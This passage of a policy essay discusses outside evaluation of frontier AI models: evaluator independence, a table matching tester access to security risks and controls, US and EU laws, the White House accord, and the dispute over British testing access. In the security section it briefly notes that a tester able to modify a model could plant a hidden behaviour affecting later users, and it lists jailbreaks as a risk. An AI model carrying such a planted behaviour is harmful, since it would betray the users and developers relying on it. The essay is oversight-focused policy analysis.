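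The first is independence. A developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The second is variety. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The third is transparency. Evaluators could publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and companies could redact material only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The fourth is protection for evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The fifth is access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

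OpenAI's current pilots fall short of the fifth condition because OpenAI restricts whom the assessors can talk to. Consulting firms may find the first condition hard to meet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture would therefore have to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic.

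The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. Transluce used it for its mental health study and METR for its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio has adopted it too. Standard terms let readers compare two reports without first working out how two private contracts differ. They also help evaluators, because a small non-profit that insists on editorial control is in a stronger position if its competitors do too.

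Several signatories run evaluation organisations, including Transluce, FAR.AI and AVERI, and would benefit from better access. But the conditions would require evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest and turn down some business. The signatories also include people whose concerns about AI differ considerably, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

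### Matching access to security controls

Companies often give security as their reason for refusing deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft and accidental leaks. It is a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The table combines the risks the report rates "high" with the controls it suggests.

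| What the tester can reach | Risks rated high | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Jailbreaks | A time limit on attacks, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Weights and activations, read only | Theft, accidental leaks | Secure enclaves, systems that block copying, session logs |
| Weights and safety controls, with power to change them | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment, vetting of testers, credentials that expire automatically |
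| Training data | Reconstruction of the company's methods, accidental leaks | Need-to-know approval, interfaces limited to the task |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental leaks | Security training, prompt notice of any incident |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry, a checklist for ending access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys, the fewest permissions that the work needs |

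Some of the most useful controls are simple and have little to do with AI. A forgotten account is dangerous whatever the tester was studying, so a company can set an expiry date when it creates the account. Other harms are harder to undo. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Every customer can already send prompts to a released product, so letting an outside tester do so on the same terms adds little risk. The high rating for jailbreaks through ordinary prompts is therefore not a good reason to keep testers away from released products. The rating is more relevant to unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

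Hurel and colleagues found that letting testers change a model's internals carried the most risk, partly because a tester could plant a hidden behaviour that would affect later users. Their list of controls has no separate entry for such tampering. The obvious remedy is to let testers change only a copy and to delete it afterwards, since fine-tuning for a safety test doesn't require access to the model that customers use.

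The ratings are expert judgements drawn from workshops and consultations with 39 people, and the researchers call them indicative. Google, which has an interest in protecting its models, supported the project, but the report argues for proportionate controls rather than blanket restrictions. It also recommends safe-harbour provisions for good-faith research and a duty to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours.

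### What the law requires

Laws on outside evaluation call for two different things: tests that measure what a model does, and compliance audits that check whether the company did what a law or its own policy required.

Suppose a company's policy is to give each new model ten hacking tasks and add extra filters if the model completes more than five. The model completes four, so the company releases it without the extra filters. An auditor checks the records and correctly reports that the company followed its policy. An outside tester with a better scaffold then gets the model to complete eight. The company passed the audit even though its model is more dangerous than the company thought. A company can also fail an audit over a harmless model if it skipped a required signature.

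*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which requires companies to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", subject to the exemption for similarly safe models.

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's safety requirements. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a company had broken a promise to use outside testers, but the law lets the company decide much of what it promises.

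| Measure | Timing | What it requires from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Tests of models, with exemptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A yearly compliance audit |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No audit |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Nothing compulsory; the state will recognise qualified verifiers |
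| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Nothing compulsory; a pilot with up to five approved verifiers |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Introduced in July 2026 | An assessment every six months by a licensed verifier |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. This helps outside testers indirectly, because a published framework gives them claims to check and an incident report may reveal a failure they hadn't thought to look for.

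Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting those whose systems pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This might attract many companies, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient verifier. A federal draft from June 2026 would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Evaluators need protection from companies that sue over bad results, as the Forum's letter argues, but protecting a careless verifier from the people harmed by a product it approved is much harder to justify.

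### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises so far. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

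Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no announced means of enforcement and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

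The auditors will thus arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They could usefully spend that time criticising the drafts. But if each company writes its own standards, six favourable audits could each mean something different. The accord is closer to the Illinois law than to the European code, since it covers whether a company's controls work and doesn't guarantee that outsiders will test every model.

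### The dispute over British access

Voluntary access can also depend on politics. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

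A reasonable argument for this order is that if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people learn what the model can do. But the British institute had years of experience testing unreleased models, and the three models were already on sale when the story appeared, so any British tester could open an account and start work. The request threatened the institute's deeper access, such as to versions without filters, and its chance to find problems before customers did.

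On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story and 19 days after the three models went on sale. An institute that relies on foreign companies' goodwill can lose access to a whole generation of models before diplomats settle a dispute.

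### Who should do the testing

Governments have the strongest case for testing models for the most dangerous knowledge. A tester may need facts that states keep secret to judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work. Governments can also pass laws that compel access, and they don't depend on AI companies for business. In May the American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Euronews' *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (2026) reported that the agreements also cover joint research and developing best practices.

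Secrecy is also the main weakness of government testing. Over the summer, the administration developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public doesn't know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or which "trusted partners" get early access. Some of the tests may have to stay classified, but there seems to be little reason to classify the list of covered models.

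Independent non-profits can publish findings that a government might withhold for diplomatic reasons or a contractor for commercial ones. They have produced much of the most detailed public evidence about released models, including METR's time horizons and Transluce's work on mental health. They can change their methods in weeks, without waiting for new regulations. But there are few of them, and they need a company's invitation to get more than ordinary access.

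Licensed private verifiers could add capacity. Lawmakers would decide what counts as safe enough, and approved organisations would compete to check whether models meet that standard. These organisations could hire faster than a government agency, and would lose their licences if they did poor work. Polling by Fathom, which promotes the idea, found that 67% of Americans viewed it positively. *Key Institutional Considerations*, whose writers belong to evaluation organisations, supports such verifiers but criticises plans that concentrate on frontier models and catastrophes. It proposes that verifiers examine particular uses, so a model might need verification for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

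The paper also proposes that when a company withholds information, the verifier could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", and an arbitrator could order the company to provide more. Refusing access would then no longer help a company pass. The larger problem with licensing is that nobody has agreed on good test methods, so a licence might give weak ones official approval.

Opening access to many researchers would bring in knowledge that none of these organisations has. A nurse who speaks Hindi or a specialist in eating disorders may notice a dangerous answer that a small team in Berkeley would miss. Stanford HAI argues that protecting such people would increase the scale, diversity and independence of evaluations. This is the cheapest of the proposals because they mostly need a safe harbour and an ordinary account. They can't examine a company's internal systems, and the quality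 of their work will vary, but a company can check a reported failure by trying to reproduce it.

Opponents of mandates argue that companies understand their models best and that the technology changes too fast for legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability" to restrain them. The opponents have a good argument against writing particular tests into law, because a law that fixed today's benchmarks could make companies spend money on saturated tests while new risks went unexamined. Their case is less convincing against a duty to let outsiders test, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

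Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the largest developers. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

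The cost of testing alone gives this charge little support. METR's assessment at Anthropic took staff time worth about $108,000 at $100 an hour. New York's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the assessment cost 0.02% of that amount. A start-up below such a threshold would pay nothing. A compulsory wait would cost far more, but it would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But if outside testing required expensive security at every developer, it could seriously burden smaller companies.

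Capture can also produce rules that look strict but rarely apply. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have let the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most harms that testers have found in released chatbots would fall far below these thresholds. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by judging each provision separately and by asking people who don't work for developers to write the thresholds.

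### Are evaluators too close to the companies?

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading companies, according to Curi. Critics also point to links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

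METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to judging what models can do. The timing rebuts only the charge that the investigator was assessing a spouse's organisation. In future, the usual remedy would be for the investigator to stay out of METR's work on OpenAI. Even without funding from developers, METR's staff may have friends at those companies or hope to work there later.

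The two parts of the criticism would probably cause opposite errors. An evaluator who is friendly with a company's staff might go easy on it, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might read too much into ambiguous evidence. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the August risk report is some evidence that METR doesn't go easy on the company. It can't rule out the second error, because an evaluator worried about catastrophe would also be likely to publish criticism.

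A shared outlook may influence which questions evaluators ask more than how they answer them. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites researchers who found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees, and warned of a "monoculture" with similar ideas about AI risk. The pattern of outside testing in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with its gap on mental health, fits this concern. The companies' priorities could explain the pattern equally well, since the companies chose what outsiders were invited to test.

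Forensic laboratories have had to guard against bias in honest, skilled experts, and AI evaluators can borrow some of their remedies. Evaluators can record their questions and methods before they see the results, and disclose personal as well as financial ties. A more direct check would be to give the same transcripts to two teams with different views of AI risk and compare their conclusions. Agreement would make it harder to attribute a finding to one movement's assumptions. If the teams disagreed, readers could see which evidence they had interpreted differently.
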